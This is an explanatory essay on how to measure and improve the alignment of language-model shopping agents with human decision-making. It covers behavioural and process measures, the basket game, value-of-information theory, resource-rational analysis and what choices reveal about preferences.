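# How to align language-model agents with human decision-making

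## What it means for an agent to decide as people do

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop, taking a step such as opening a web page, receiving the result, and continuing until it completes the task. People now use such agents to search, compare and buy on their behalf. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) observe in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* that many of these uses rest on the unstated assumption that an agent facing uncertainty will react roughly as a person would, or more rationally. Researchers in psychology, economics and computer science have begun to test this assumption, and they mean several different things by "aligned" with human decision-making.

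When a person types "buy me a kettle for under £40" into a shopping assistant, the assistant's software puts the request into a prompt, the text that the model receives as input, along with general instructions and a list of tools. A tool is a function that the model can call by writing its name and a few details. One tool searches the shop, another opens a product page, and another pays. The model writes a call to the search tool, the software runs the search and adds the results to the prompt, and the model uses the updated prompt to write its next call. It may open any number of product pages before it pays, including none.

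All of this happens at inference time, when the model is in use and its weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed, so only the input can change. A developer who dislikes how the agent shops can rewrite the prompt, for example by adding records of how people made similar decisions, called human demonstrations. The developer can also change the weights by training the model further. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. In post-training, developers then adjust it to follow instructions, please the people who rate its answers or solve tasks. Researchers often call a model "aligned" once it has gone through post-training, and *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses the word this way. A model that is aligned in this sense may or may not choose as people do.

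### Four senses of alignment with human decisions

In the most literal sense, an agent decides as people do when it makes the same choices. An agent shopping for a kettle might buy the one a particular person would have bought or, over thousands of runs, buy each kettle about as often as shoppers do. For groups, *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) uses the term "behavioral alignment" for the extent to which simulated subjects' decisions correspond to those of human participants. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, measured the match one person at a time. Their 267 American subjects chose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. In 13 new pairs, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time, an agent that saw a subject's past choices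 correctly predicted 74% of that subject's choices, and an agent that saw only the written instructions predicted 71%.

An agent can also match people's results, for example by buying an equally good kettle for as little money and effort. Or it can match how people search and weigh their options, opening about as many pages as a person would, giving weight to the same features and stopping at a similar point.

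The remaining sense is that the agent chooses what the user would endorse on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines this "reflective endorsement" as the degree to which a person still supports a course of events when they judge it by the preferences they hold at the end of it. The time of judgement matters because a user may be pleased with a kettle in its first week and regret buying it after a year of limescale.

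An agent can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose the shop lists its best-value kettle first, and most people look around and then buy it. An agent that buys the first item without opening a page makes the same choice and gets the same result, but does none of the search. If a seller then pays for the top position, the agent buys the sponsored kettle, while people who read reviews choose a different one. A more diligent agent opens all 200 product pages and finds a better kettle for less. It gets a better result than people do, but its choice and its search are both unlike theirs. A third agent imitates shoppers closely, opening three pages and responding to a crossed-out price as many of them do, and buys a kettle that its user regrets within a month.

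Following the instruction to the letter does not guarantee any of the four. In Ellis and Huang's example, a traveller tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller never thought to rule out.

Experiments also show that a model can outperform people without deciding as they do. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares five models from 2024 and 2025 with 360 people on three standard psychological tests, with 120 people taking each. In one, players guess whether a coin is in a red or a blue box and stake part of their points on the guess. People staked roughly a quarter of their points when the boxes were split six to four, and staked more as the odds improved. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1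 staked around 90% whatever the odds, and earned the highest totals. The totals alone would show that these two models did better than people at the task, but not that they hardly adjusted to risk.

### Outcome measures, process measures and the KS distance

An outcome measure is a score for what a decision earned or whether it was correct, such as a kettle's value to the user minus its price. A process measure is a score for how the decision-maker reached the decision, including what it looked up, in what order, and when it stopped. Outcome measures are easier to collect, and most tests of agents rely on them.

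Comparing processes means comparing a crowd of people with a crowd of model runs, and people differ among themselves. Cherep and colleagues handled this with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance. In their task, players paid to reveal hidden values before they chose, and the measure compares how many values people and models revealed. For every number x, take the share of people who stopped within x reveals, F_people(x), and the share of model runs that did, F_model(x). The KS distance is the largest gap between the two shares:

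D = max over x of |F_people(x) − F_model(x)|

D runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that do not overlap. If 60% of people but 10% of model runs stop within three reveals, the gap at three is 0.5, so D is at least 0.5. D is larger if the gap is wider at another number of reveals. In these invented figures, where everyone stops after one, three, five or eight reveals, the gap is widest at five, and D is 0.6.

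| Stopped within | 1 reveal | 3 reveals | 5 reveals | 8 reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Model runs | 5% | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| Gap | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |

The distance captures differences that an average hides. If people spread themselves evenly between one and nine reveals and a model always stops at five, both average five, yet D is about 0.44. But the distance does not show whether the model searched too much or too little. It also ignores which values the player revealed, so a model that opens a whole row can score the same as a person who chooses cells carefully. A distance of 0 is not a realistic target, since two groups of people will never match exactly. Cherep and colleagues therefore repeatedly split their human participants into halves and used the average distance between the halves as a benchmark.

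### Bounded rationality, choice architecture and nudges

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon argued that a theory of choice should be based on a kind of rational behaviour "compatible with the access to information and the computational capacities" that organisms really have (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). The term "bounded rationality" now covers a wide family of accounts of good decision-making by agents with limited time, knowledge and computing power. On such an account, it can be sensible to choose a kettle after looking at three, rather than read 200 reviews to save £2.

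Searchers who can't examine every option depend on how the shop presents them. Choice architecture is the way someone arranges and presents options, and a nudge is a feature of it that shifts choices without removing any of them. In the kettle shop, the order of the list, a badge marked "our pick" and a warranty box that starts out ticked are all nudges. Some nudges are worth following. In the experiment by Cherep and colleagues, a simple rule picked the default option, so accepting it helped on average, while the suggested options were random, so following them had no such benefit. An agent that ignored every nudge would lose useful information, but following every nudge would let whoever designed the page make its decisions.

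### Who wants which kind of alignment

Some researchers and firms use models as stand-ins for people to try out a survey, a policy or a new web page. The models need to make the same choices people make, including the same errors. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) compares models with real online customers and reports that untuned models tend to buy more than people do, so a shop that tested its kettle page on them would probably expect too many sales. It concludes that such agents may already be useful for usability testing, but not for comparing two versions of a page, where small differences in behaviour decide the result.

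Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, add that simulators need to reproduce the spread of human behaviour as well as its average. Of the 21 simulation studies they reviewed, fourteen compared the models with human data or earlier findings. All fourteen checked the average, but only nine checked the spread, and most of those nine found that the models varied less than people do. They also point out that training that removes a model's biases can make it unsuitable for research into how biases shape society.

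It is less clear how much simulators need to reproduce the human decision process. Wu and colleagues note that realistic group patterns can arise from crude individual rules. However, *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) describes models that reproduced human biases accurately but, when their only instruction was to act like humans, mostly failed to reproduce how mental load changes those biases. Such models would simulate tired shoppers inaccurately.

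A person who delegates a purchase may want a better kettle than they would have found themselves, but they also need some idea of what the agent will do with their money. People are not good at judging this. Ellis and Huang asked subjects to choose between an agent that saw their past choices and one that had their instructions, and the share who picked the more accurate agent was not significantly above the 50% expected from random guessing. In the formal model of *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people who project their own preferences onto an AI system are more inclined to delegate to it. Because they decide based on what they expect the system to do, a mistaken expectation can lead them to delegate as easily as a correct one.

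Surveys suggest that users deal with this by keeping some control. Among 289 American adults in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), many favoured "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps oversight or the final say. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. One recommended the decision that the participant's measured values favoured, one argued from those values but recommended the opposite decision, and one argued from those values and recommended the decision they favoured. For advice, participants most often preferred the adviser that shared their reasons but not their decision (40% of choices). When they considered new tasks, preferences moved towards the adviser that shared both. Participants chose no adviser 12% of the time when deciding which to consult,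 and 38% of the time when deciding which to let act. The tasks were hypothetical and concerned family and work, and people are less anxious about small decisions such as buying a kettle, but the results suggest that agreeing with users' values is not enough for them to let an agent act.

### Whether agents should copy human biases

In this literature, a bias is a systematic departure from a standard of rational choice, such as logic or probability theory. People who use agents to simulate human behavior want the agents to copy these biases, for the reasons above. Researchers disagree about whether an agent that acts on someone's behalf should have them.

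One argument for copying human biases is that they can be useful shortcuts. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) argues that a bias is useful only if its direction and size improve overall accuracy, so a bias that helps in one setting may do harm in another. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), which scores answers separately for being correct and for being human-like, allows that copying human biases may also benefit systems that collaborate with people.

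The argument I find hardest to dismiss is that an apparent bias may be something the person cares about.

Ellis and Huang tested for a well-known pattern in which people prefer a sure sum to a gamble on a larger one, but switch to the gamble when the chances of winning either prize shrink in the same proportion. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules out this switch. Yet someone who chooses the sure sum may stand by that choice on reflection, and an agent that treated the pattern as an error and corrected it would take risks that its user had declined.

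One argument against copying human decision-making is that biases harm people. Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, argues that biases and poor information lead shoppers to make choices that hurt them later, such as buying a cheap kettle that fails within a year. AI "choice engines" could help people avoid such mistakes while leaving them free to choose otherwise. People also use shortcuts because their capacities are limited. Cherep and colleagues note that models do not share people's biological limits on computation, so a shortcut that saves a tired shopper an evening may save an agent very little.

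An agent may also copy a human bias in cases where what made it reasonable no longer applies. According to *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models pick up human biases from their training text even when that text explicitly calls them biases. An agent could then avoid losses because its training text describes people avoiding them, whether or not its user minds losing.

Correcting biases also carries risks. Sunstein warns that choice engines may show human biases or new ones, and that self-interested firms may use them to exploit shoppers. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to Sunstein, argues that an engine that works is the greater danger. If people deserve freedom of choice because they know their own interests best, the case for that freedom weakens when an engine can identify those interests better than they can.

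*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) considers whether AI systems should replicate human cognitive limits and concludes that "there is no clear answer here". Much of the disagreement goes away once the system's purpose is specified. A simulated shopper should be swayed by a crossed-out price as often as real shoppers are. An agent with the user's bank card should copy the user's tastes and tolerance for risk, but not the mistakes the user would regret. Tastes and mistakes are hard to tell apart, because someone who has never paid more than £25 for a kettle may be thrifty, or may never have scrolled down to the more expensive ones.

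### The claim to be tested

Cherep and colleagues conclude that neither optimising outcomes nor supplying human data at inference time is enough on its own to align language-model agents with human decision-making. They call for tests of whether agents stay robust when the choice architecture changes, whether they respond to the value of information (how much a piece of information should improve the decision), and whether they keep to a stable search strategy (a rule for what to look up next and when to stop).

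The claim is about whether the remedies are sufficient, so evidence that either one helps does not refute it. Whether it is true also depends on what alignment means. If alignment means getting the same results as people, an agent that has learned to get them is aligned, at least under the conditions it was trained in. The claim is stronger for an agent that should search as people do, or choose what its user would endorse, when the shop rearranges its page.

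Several kinds of evidence bear on whether an agent decides as people do. The theory of costly search gives a standard for when looking further is worthwhile, and the theory of inference from choices shows how much a reward or a record of decisions can reveal about the underlying decision rule. Controlled games let researchers compare people and models on identical problems, and shopping experiments and market data show whether the differences persist in realistic settings. Prompting experiments test directly whether showing agents how people decided makes them decide more like people. Cherep and colleagues ran one with 12 human-played games in the prompt. They evaluated finished models and trained none, so their finding that some models earned as much as people while searching quite differently is only indirect evidence about optimising for outcomes. Only training experiments can show how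 an agent's search changes when developers reward it for results alone, or teach it from records of how people searched.

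## Theory: when a piece of information is worth its cost

A shopper who has read about three kettles has to decide whether to read about a fourth. Reading more takes time and helps only if it might change which kettle they buy. Decision theorists have worked out when looking further is worthwhile. The basket game, a simple laboratory task, expresses this problem in numbers, and both people and language models can play it.

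### The rules of the basket game

*Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2023) used the game to study how nudges change people's decisions, and Cherep and colleagues later rebuilt it as text for language models. The player sees a table with a row for each prize and a column for each basket. Each prize is worth a fixed number of points, at least one, and the points for all the prizes add up to 30. Each cell holds a number from 0 to 10, the number of that prize in the basket. The player can see the points but not the numbers in the cells, and pays to open cells one at a time. After opening as many as they like, or none, they choose a basket.

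payoff = (p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + …) − price of all the cells opened

Here p₁ is the number of points each first prize is worth, and n₁ is how many of that prize the chosen basket contains. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) shows a table with five prizes worth 1, 3, 8, 17 and 1 points. A basket holding 4, 6, 5, 8 and 2 of them, respectively, would be worth 200 points, 136 of them from the 17-point prize. A player who opened three cells at 2 points each and then chose this basket would finish with 194 points.

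Most versions of the game charge 2 points per cell. The tables range from two prizes and two baskets to five prizes and six baskets. Cells average 5 points, so a basket chosen at random is worth 30 × 5 = 150 points on average. Human players earned one cent for every 30 points, so the stakes are small.

A player can learn what a cell contains only by opening it, so the list of opened cells shows what the player knew at each moment. Psychologists call this kind of method process tracing. A shopper, by contrast, may glance at a price without leaving a record.

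### The value of information

Let μᵢ be the payoff that a player expects from basket i, given the cells opened so far. A player who stops now should take the basket with the highest μᵢ. Opening another cell, c, will change some of these expectations, and the player can then choose again. The value of the information in c is the expected best payoff after looking, minus the best expected payoff now:

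value of c = E[ maxᵢ μᵢ after opening c ] − maxᵢ μᵢ now

E stands for the average over everything the cell might contain. The look is worthwhile if its value exceeds its price.

Under this definition, information is valuable only if it might change a choice. If the player would take the same basket whatever the cell contained, opening it is worth nothing, however uncertain its contents are. Similarly, a shopper who won't spend more than £40 on a kettle gains nothing by reading reviews of an £80 one.

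Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, developed this idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966), which asked how much a decision-maker should pay to learn an uncertain quantity before acting. In 1968 J. E. Matheson extended the question to the economic value of analysis and computation. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then applied the idea to how long a machine should compute before acting. A chess program, for instance, should keep analysing a move only while the expected improvement is worth the time. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that Russell and Wefald's "value of computation" covers more future steps than the formula above. It is the expected improvement from doing one computation and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the cost of the whole sequence.

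### A worked example

Suppose there are two baskets and two prizes, worth 25 and 5 points. Each of the four basket-prize cells is equally likely to contain a 3 or a 7, and opening a cell costs 2 points.

A player who opens nothing expects 150 points from either basket.

Suppose the player opens the first basket's cell in the 25-point row and then stops. If it contains a 7, the basket is worth 25 × 7 = 175 points plus an expected 25 from the other prize, so the player takes it and expects 200. If it contains a 3, the basket's expected value is only 100, so the player takes the other basket and expects 150. The average of 200 and 150 is 175, so after subtracting the 2 points for opening the cell, the player expects 173.

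Looking in the 5-point row helps much less. A 7 there raises the basket's expected worth to 160. A 3 lowers it to 140, so the player takes the other basket for 150. The average is 155, or 153 after subtracting the price of looking.

A player who opens all four cells always finds the better basket. Each basket is worth 90, 110, 190 or 210 points with equal probability, and the better of two such baskets averages 177.5. Opening the four cells costs 8 points, which leaves an average of 169.5.

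| Search strategy | Average worth of chosen basket | Price paid | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open nothing | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Open one cell in the 5-point row | 155 | 2 | 153 |
| Open one cell in the 25-point row | 175 | 2 | 173 |
| Open all four cells | 177.5 | 8 | 169.5 |

The player who opens all four cells is wasteful, since the last three looks add 2.5 points and cost 6. Yet this player finishes only 3.5 points, or 2%, behind the one who makes a single well-chosen look, so an evaluator who compared their payoffs would think them nearly alike. The KS distance between their distributions of cells opened would be 1, the maximum, because one always opens one cell and the other always opens four.

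Counting how many cells players open can also mislead in the opposite direction. The players who open one cell each have a KS distance of 0, although one looks in the right row and earns 20 points more. Expected information gain, which measures how much a look should reduce uncertainty, wouldn't distinguish them either, because every cell here is equally likely to hold a 3 or a 7. To tell these players apart, an evaluator needs to know how much each look could improve the choice.

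The best strategy also depends on how many points the player loses by opening a cell. If the player lost none, they should open all four and earn 177.5. An agent that can get information more easily than a person may therefore be right to search more, but not in the basket game, where both lose the same number of points per cell.

### Deciding how to decide

The decision-maker must decide which cell to open, if any, and decide again after every reveal. Researchers model this as a metalevel Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, each action brings a reward and moves the decision-maker from one state to another with known probabilities. In the metalevel version, the states are the decision-maker's beliefs and the actions are computations, meaning anything that refines those beliefs.

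In the basket game, the state is the current pattern of closed and opened cells with their contents. The available actions are to open any closed cell or to stop. Opening a cell brings a negative reward, its price, and leads to one of several new states depending on what the cell contains. Stopping brings the expected payoff of the best-looking basket and ends the game. The value V of a state b is then the better of stopping and making the best possible look:

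V(b) = max { maxᵢ μᵢ , max over c of ( −price of c + E[ V(b after c) ] ) }

Because V appears on the right-hand side, the formula accounts for every later reveal. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) uses the term "metalevel policy" for a rule that assigns a computation to each belief. A metalevel policy is a precise version of what researchers more loosely call a search strategy.

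The worked example has only 81 states, because each of the four cells is closed, a 3 or a 7. A patient person can solve it by working backwards from the states where every cell is open and the player can only stop. The best policy is to open one cell in the 25-point row and then stop, whatever the cell contains. Continuing after that first look, even in the best possible way, would lower the player's score by half a point on average.

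The full game is far too large to solve like this. Five prizes and five baskets make 25 cells, and each cell is either closed or shows one of eleven values. That gives 12²⁵ possible states, roughly a billion billion billion, so both people and models must use some kind of shortcut.

### Looking one step ahead

Russell and Wefald proposed an approximation that treats each look as if it were the last. The player calculates the value of opening each cell, assuming they must choose immediately afterwards, opens the best one if it is worth its price, and repeats. This rule gives the right answer in the worked example because, after the first look, no single further look can change the player's choice.

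The one-step rule fails when one look cannot change the choice but two together can. Suppose the two prizes are worth 15 points each and one basket is open, with a 6 in each cell, so it is worth 180 points. The other basket is closed, and each of its cells is equally likely to contain a 3 or a 7. If the player opens one of these cells and finds a 7, the closed basket's expected worth rises to 180. If they find a 3, it falls to 120. Neither result makes the closed basket better than the open one, so under the one-step rule the look is worth zero and the player takes the 180 points.

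A player who thinks two steps ahead opens the first cell, stops if it contains a 3, and opens the second if it contains a 7. Both cells contain a 7 a quarter of the time, and the basket is then worth 210. Across all outcomes, the player's basket is worth 187.5 on average. The looks cost 3 points on average, because the player makes the second one only half the time, so this plan earns 184.5. The one-step rule never opens a cell and earns 4.5 points less.

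Hay, Russell and two colleagues proved in *Selecting Computations* (2012) that whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, the optimal policy also computes further, though perhaps in a different place. A player who follows the rule may therefore stop too early but will never keep searching when they should stop. This short-sightedness could explain why an agent opens too few cells, but not why it opens whole rows at 2 points a cell.

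The rule also takes little computation, since the work grows only in proportion to the number of possible looks. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020) report in *Optimal nudging* that it behaves much like the optimal policy in an older laboratory task with a similar structure, and that it explains people's behaviour in that task nearly as well.

### Resource-rational analysis

The metalevel problem gives a precise meaning to the idea that people with limited time and attention can still decide well. *Resource-rational analysis* (Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2020) describes the general method. Researchers first describe the problem that a mental process solves. They then make assumptions about which operations the mind can perform and how much time and attention each one takes, and derive the strategy that best balances good decisions against the use of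 these resources. They compare this strategy with what people do and, if the two differ, revise the assumptions and try again.

Expected utility theory compares a person with someone who already knows and weighs everything relevant, so ignoring a prize counts as an error. A resource-rational model allows for the cost of looking, so even the ideal player in the worked example ignores the 5-point row and picks the worse basket one time in eight. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* proposes that people's rules of thumb may be adaptations to their environment and to limits on their time and computing power, and uses this idea to derive heuristics automatically.

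The method also separates the price of a reveal, which the game sets and is the same for everyone, from the effort of multiplying, remembering and comparing, which depends on the player. The two are easy to confuse when comparing people with models. Two players could both be resource-rational and still search differently because one finds the arithmetic harder.

### Nudges as changes to the search problem

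Callaway and colleagues treat a decision as a search with costs. In their framework, a nudge alters the metalevel problem of which mental operations to perform. This changes the best sequence of operations and so influences what people choose, but it leaves their preferences the same. The four nudges in the basket game change different parts of the metalevel problem.

A default changes what the player believes at the start, because the experimenters choose the basket that would be worth most if every prize counted equally. In the worked example, the default's cells average 5.75 instead of 5. A player who knew the rule could accept the default without looking and earn 172.5 points on average, only half a point less than the best possible search without a default. If the prizes were worth 15 points each, the default would always be at least as good as the other basket, so looking further would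 waste points. With prizes worth 25 and 5, checking the default's 25-point cell is just worthwhile, since it gains 2.5 points on average and costs 2. So a careful player should nearly always accept defaults when the prizes are similar in value, and should check more often when they are not.

A suggestion offers a randomly chosen basket and opens its highest cell for free. In an example from Cherep and colleagues, the game recommends a basket because it contains eight of a prize worth 19 points. Those eight alone are worth 152 points, more than an average unopened basket, so the advice is worth considering. If the prize were worth 1 point, the recommendation would be worded just as enthusiastically, but the same eight would raise the basket's expected worth by 3 points at most.

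With highlighting, a player loses 1 point for each cell viewed in one randomly chosen row and 3 points for each cell viewed in the others. Suppose the highlighted row in the worked example is the one worth 5 points. A player who views one cell there earns 154 points, while a player who views one cell in the 25-point row earns 172. If both prizes were worth 15 points, the smaller deduction would be a good reason to prefer the highlighted row.

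Optimal nudges open six cells before the player starts. Three are always random, and in the best version the researchers' model chooses the other three to maximise the expected reward of a resource-rational player. A simpler version opens the three cells whose values are furthest from the average of 5. This can pick less useful cells, because a 10 in a 1-point row adds only 5 points more to a basket's worth than an average cell would, while a 7 in a 17-point row adds 34 more.

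Which nudge is optimal depends on the designer's goal. In their 2020 paper, Callaway and colleagues describe a nudge that improves the player's choice, one that improves the choice and reduces effort, and one that makes the player as likely as possible to pick a particular option. The last kind makes it easier to find out good things about the favoured option or bad things about its rivals. A seller could use this method as easily as a public health agency could, while revealing only true facts.

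### How well the model fits people

The 2020 paper tested the approach on a different task. Participants chose between six lotteries, each paying an amount that depended on the colour of a randomly drawn ball. They knew how likely each colour was, but many of the payouts were hidden, and revealing one took up to four clicks, each costing one point. Revealing every payout would have cost 36 points on average, and the researchers had 6 points to spend on making some of them cheaper to reveal. On half of the problems, they spread this discount at random. On the other half, an algorithm chose where to put it, assuming that people look one step ahead.

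The 150 online participants earned an average of 89.66 points per problem with the algorithm's discounts and 81.55 with random ones. They also spent less on clicks with the algorithm's discounts, 3.48 points against 3.99, so they made better choices with less searching. This shows that the model is useful for designing nudges. It is weaker evidence that people search the way the model does, since a well-placed discount could help people who follow many different strategies.

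The 2023 study is a closer test because it compared predictions about defaults, suggestions and highlighting with records of which cells people opened. Callaway and colleagues report that their models account for the known effects of all three nudges and that the experiments confirmed the predictions in each case. Their optimal nudges also improved people's decisions more than intuitive ones did. Average payoffs were roughly 163 points when all the free cells were random, 170 when some were extreme and 175 when the model chose them.

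People still score below the resource-rational optimum, which Cherep and colleagues put at about 184 points, against 150 for random play. In the versions without nudges, people averaged between 161 and 171 points, roughly a third to two-thirds of the way from random play to the optimum. This comparison is rough because it uses a single optimum for tables of different sizes, but it suggests that the model is better at predicting which way a nudge will move people than at predicting how well they will do.

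Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in planning. They derived optimal strategies for planning with limited resources and used mouse tracking to see how people planned. People adapted their strategies to the problem broadly as the optimal model predicted, and no single rule of thumb explained their behaviour as a whole. But people also departed from the model in systematic ways, which the researchers suggest might reflect unidentified mental limits.

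The framework leaves out what a nudge communicates. The 2020 paper acknowledges that people may work out why someone arranged the options a certain way and respond to that. A shopper may accept a default because they take it as advice, or reject it because they suspect the shop of clearing old stock. *Nudges for Thinkers* argues that researchers wrongly treat people as lazy, capacity-limited and unaware of why they act, when people actively determine their own behaviour. Resource-rational analysis avoids part of this criticism, since it doesn't treat decision-makers as lazy. But it still explains nudges mainly through limited capacity, whereas someone with plenty of time might follow a suggestion simply because they trust whoever made it.

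### Whether any behaviour could count as rational

The best-known objection to resource-rational analysis is that almost any behaviour can be made to look optimal if the researcher is free to choose the costs. In the worked example, a player who never opens a cell earns 150 points instead of 173, but this is the best strategy if they find each look so tiresome that the effort is equivalent to losing more than 23 points, on top of the price. Likewise, opening every cell could be optimal for a player who enjoys opening them.

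A cost becomes testable once the researcher fixes it and applies it to new cases. Suppose the prizes in the same game were worth ten times as much. A look in the more valuable row would then gain the player 250 points on average, so someone who avoided looking only because of the effort should now look. If they still don't, the explanation is wrong. Some behaviour can't be explained by any cost that is the same for every cell. For example, it is never best to open one cell in the 5-point row and then stop, because any cost low enough to justify that look would also justify opening a 25-point cell next.

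The reply works well in the basket game, where the experimenter sets the price of a reveal and can change it. It is weaker when researchers revise the costs after seeing the data, as the method's last step allows. The 2022 planning study attributes people's departures from its model to undiscovered mental limits. That may be right, but the explanation has no support until someone identifies those limits and uses them to predict something new.

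*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* points out that finding the best strategy under limited resources can be harder than the original decision, so a person cannot be expected to do it each time. Resource-rational accounts can avoid this problem by supposing that evolution has already found good strategies. The paper proves that evolution's search for them is also intractable, meaning that no method can solve the problem in general within a realistic time. This counts against the claim that human minds are exactly optimal given their limits. It is a weaker objection to using the optimum as a benchmark, because a researcher who has calculated the best strategy for a small game can measure how far people or models are from it without assuming that anyone has reached it.

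Outside the laboratory, no experimenter sets a price for each piece of information a person looks at. Callaway and colleagues point out that in real settings researchers would have to infer the decision process from behaviour. Someone who buys a kettle after opening one page may be busy, may dislike shopping, or may have stopped too soon. If a researcher estimates how much this person values their time by assuming that they stopped at the right moment, that estimate cannot be used as evidence that they stopped at the right moment.

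## Theory: what rewards and human choices leave undetermined

The usual ways to align an agent with human decisions leave several gaps, including the difficulty of telling a busy shopper from one who stopped too soon. Records of what people chose fit many explanations of how they chose, and they cover only the situations those people faced. A reward for good results doesn't penalize drawbacks that the developer left out.

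### Why choices don't separate wants from mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer what someone wants from what they do. The methods look for a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation, that would explain the person's behaviour. Most versions assume that the person acts optimally, apart from random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what can be inferred from behaviour without this assumption.

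They divide a person into a reward function, R, and a "planner", p, which turns a reward function into a policy, meaning a complete rule for what to do in every situation. An observer sees only the policy, π:

π = p(R)

Many different pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy. Suppose a shopper always accepts the kettle that the shop has preselected. The shopper may like that kettle and choose sensibly, have no preference and accept whatever the shop suggests, or dislike the kettle and consistently choose what they like least. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer wouldn't help. Whatever an agent then does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss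 under some reward function that fits the evidence.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's choices doesn't help identify what the person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. "This person wants exactly what they do" is among the simplest explanations, because a program can build it directly from the person's policy. The reversed explanation, in which the person wants the opposite and plans perversely, is about as simple as the true one, since it only adds two minus signs. These results hold for any programming language that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones.

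The paper concludes that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation can't supply them. People make these assumptions all the time. For example, anyone who sees a friend put salt in their tea assumes it was a mistake.

### A shopper who takes the default 90 times in 100

Most methods for learning from choices use the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It makes better options more likely without making them certain:

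P(a) ∝ exp(β U(a))

U(a) is the utility of option a, and β is the precision. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very high β they nearly always choose the best option. With two options, a and b, the rule becomes

log( P(a) / P(b) ) = β ( U(a) − U(b) )

Suppose a shopper takes the default kettle in 90 of 100 choices. The odds are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. The choices therefore reveal only that precision multiplied by the difference in utility is about 2.2. With utility in pounds, every row of this table fits equally well:

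| Precision β | Extra utility of the default | What the shopper is like |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | £22 | Strong preference, erratic choices |
| 1 | £2.20 | Moderate preference, moderate consistency |
| 10 | £0.22 | Slight preference, very consistent choices |
| −1 | −£2.20 | Prefers the other kettle, usually chooses against their own preference |

The softmax rule normally requires β to be positive, which excludes the last row. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and few people would dispute it.

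The same ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers and then train a language model to score well on it. Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that doubling the rewards and halving the precision leaves every choice probability unchanged. The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of the shopper's next choice, since every row gives 90%, but it matters when an agent has to weigh the kettle against something else. The agent should pay £5 more for the default if it is worth an extra £22 to the shopper, but not if it is worth an extra 22p.

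*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) shows that known sums of money can separate the two quantities. Suppose the shop takes £5 off the other kettle, and the shopper now takes the default 75 times in 100. The odds fall to 3 to 1, and their logarithm falls by 1.1, from 2.2 to 1.1. The precision is therefore 0.22 per pound, and the default is worth £10 more to this shopper (2.2 / 0.22). This assumes that the shopper treats the discount as £5 and not as a sign that something is wrong with the kettle.

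A developer who only wants to know how someone trades price against quality can fix the scale by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes the weights on different attributes add up to one, which allows precision to be estimated separately if the comparisons are varied enough. The convention doesn't show how much the person cares about the choice as a whole.

The figure of 2.2 also assumes that being the default has no effect of its own. A more general form of the rule, which Pitis also discusses, multiplies each option's weight by a starting tendency to choose it. A shopper with no preference between the kettles and a 9-to-1 habit of accepting defaults would also take the default 90 times in 100. Swapping the default helps separate the habit from the preference. Suppose the shopper takes kettle A 90 times in 100 when A is the default, and kettle B 80 times in 100 when B is. These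 odds, 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, fit a habit that multiplies the default's odds by 6 and a preference that multiplies A's odds by 1.5. Without a default, the shopper would choose A 60 times in 100. The experiment measures the habit but can't show whether it is a mistake or reasonable trust in the shop.

### Modelling ignorance and temptation

Another way to narrow the possibilities is to describe people's errors explicitly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds false beliefs and temptation to the softmax rule. It models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, under which someone can take $100 now over $110 tomorrow but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. The paper's program infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together.

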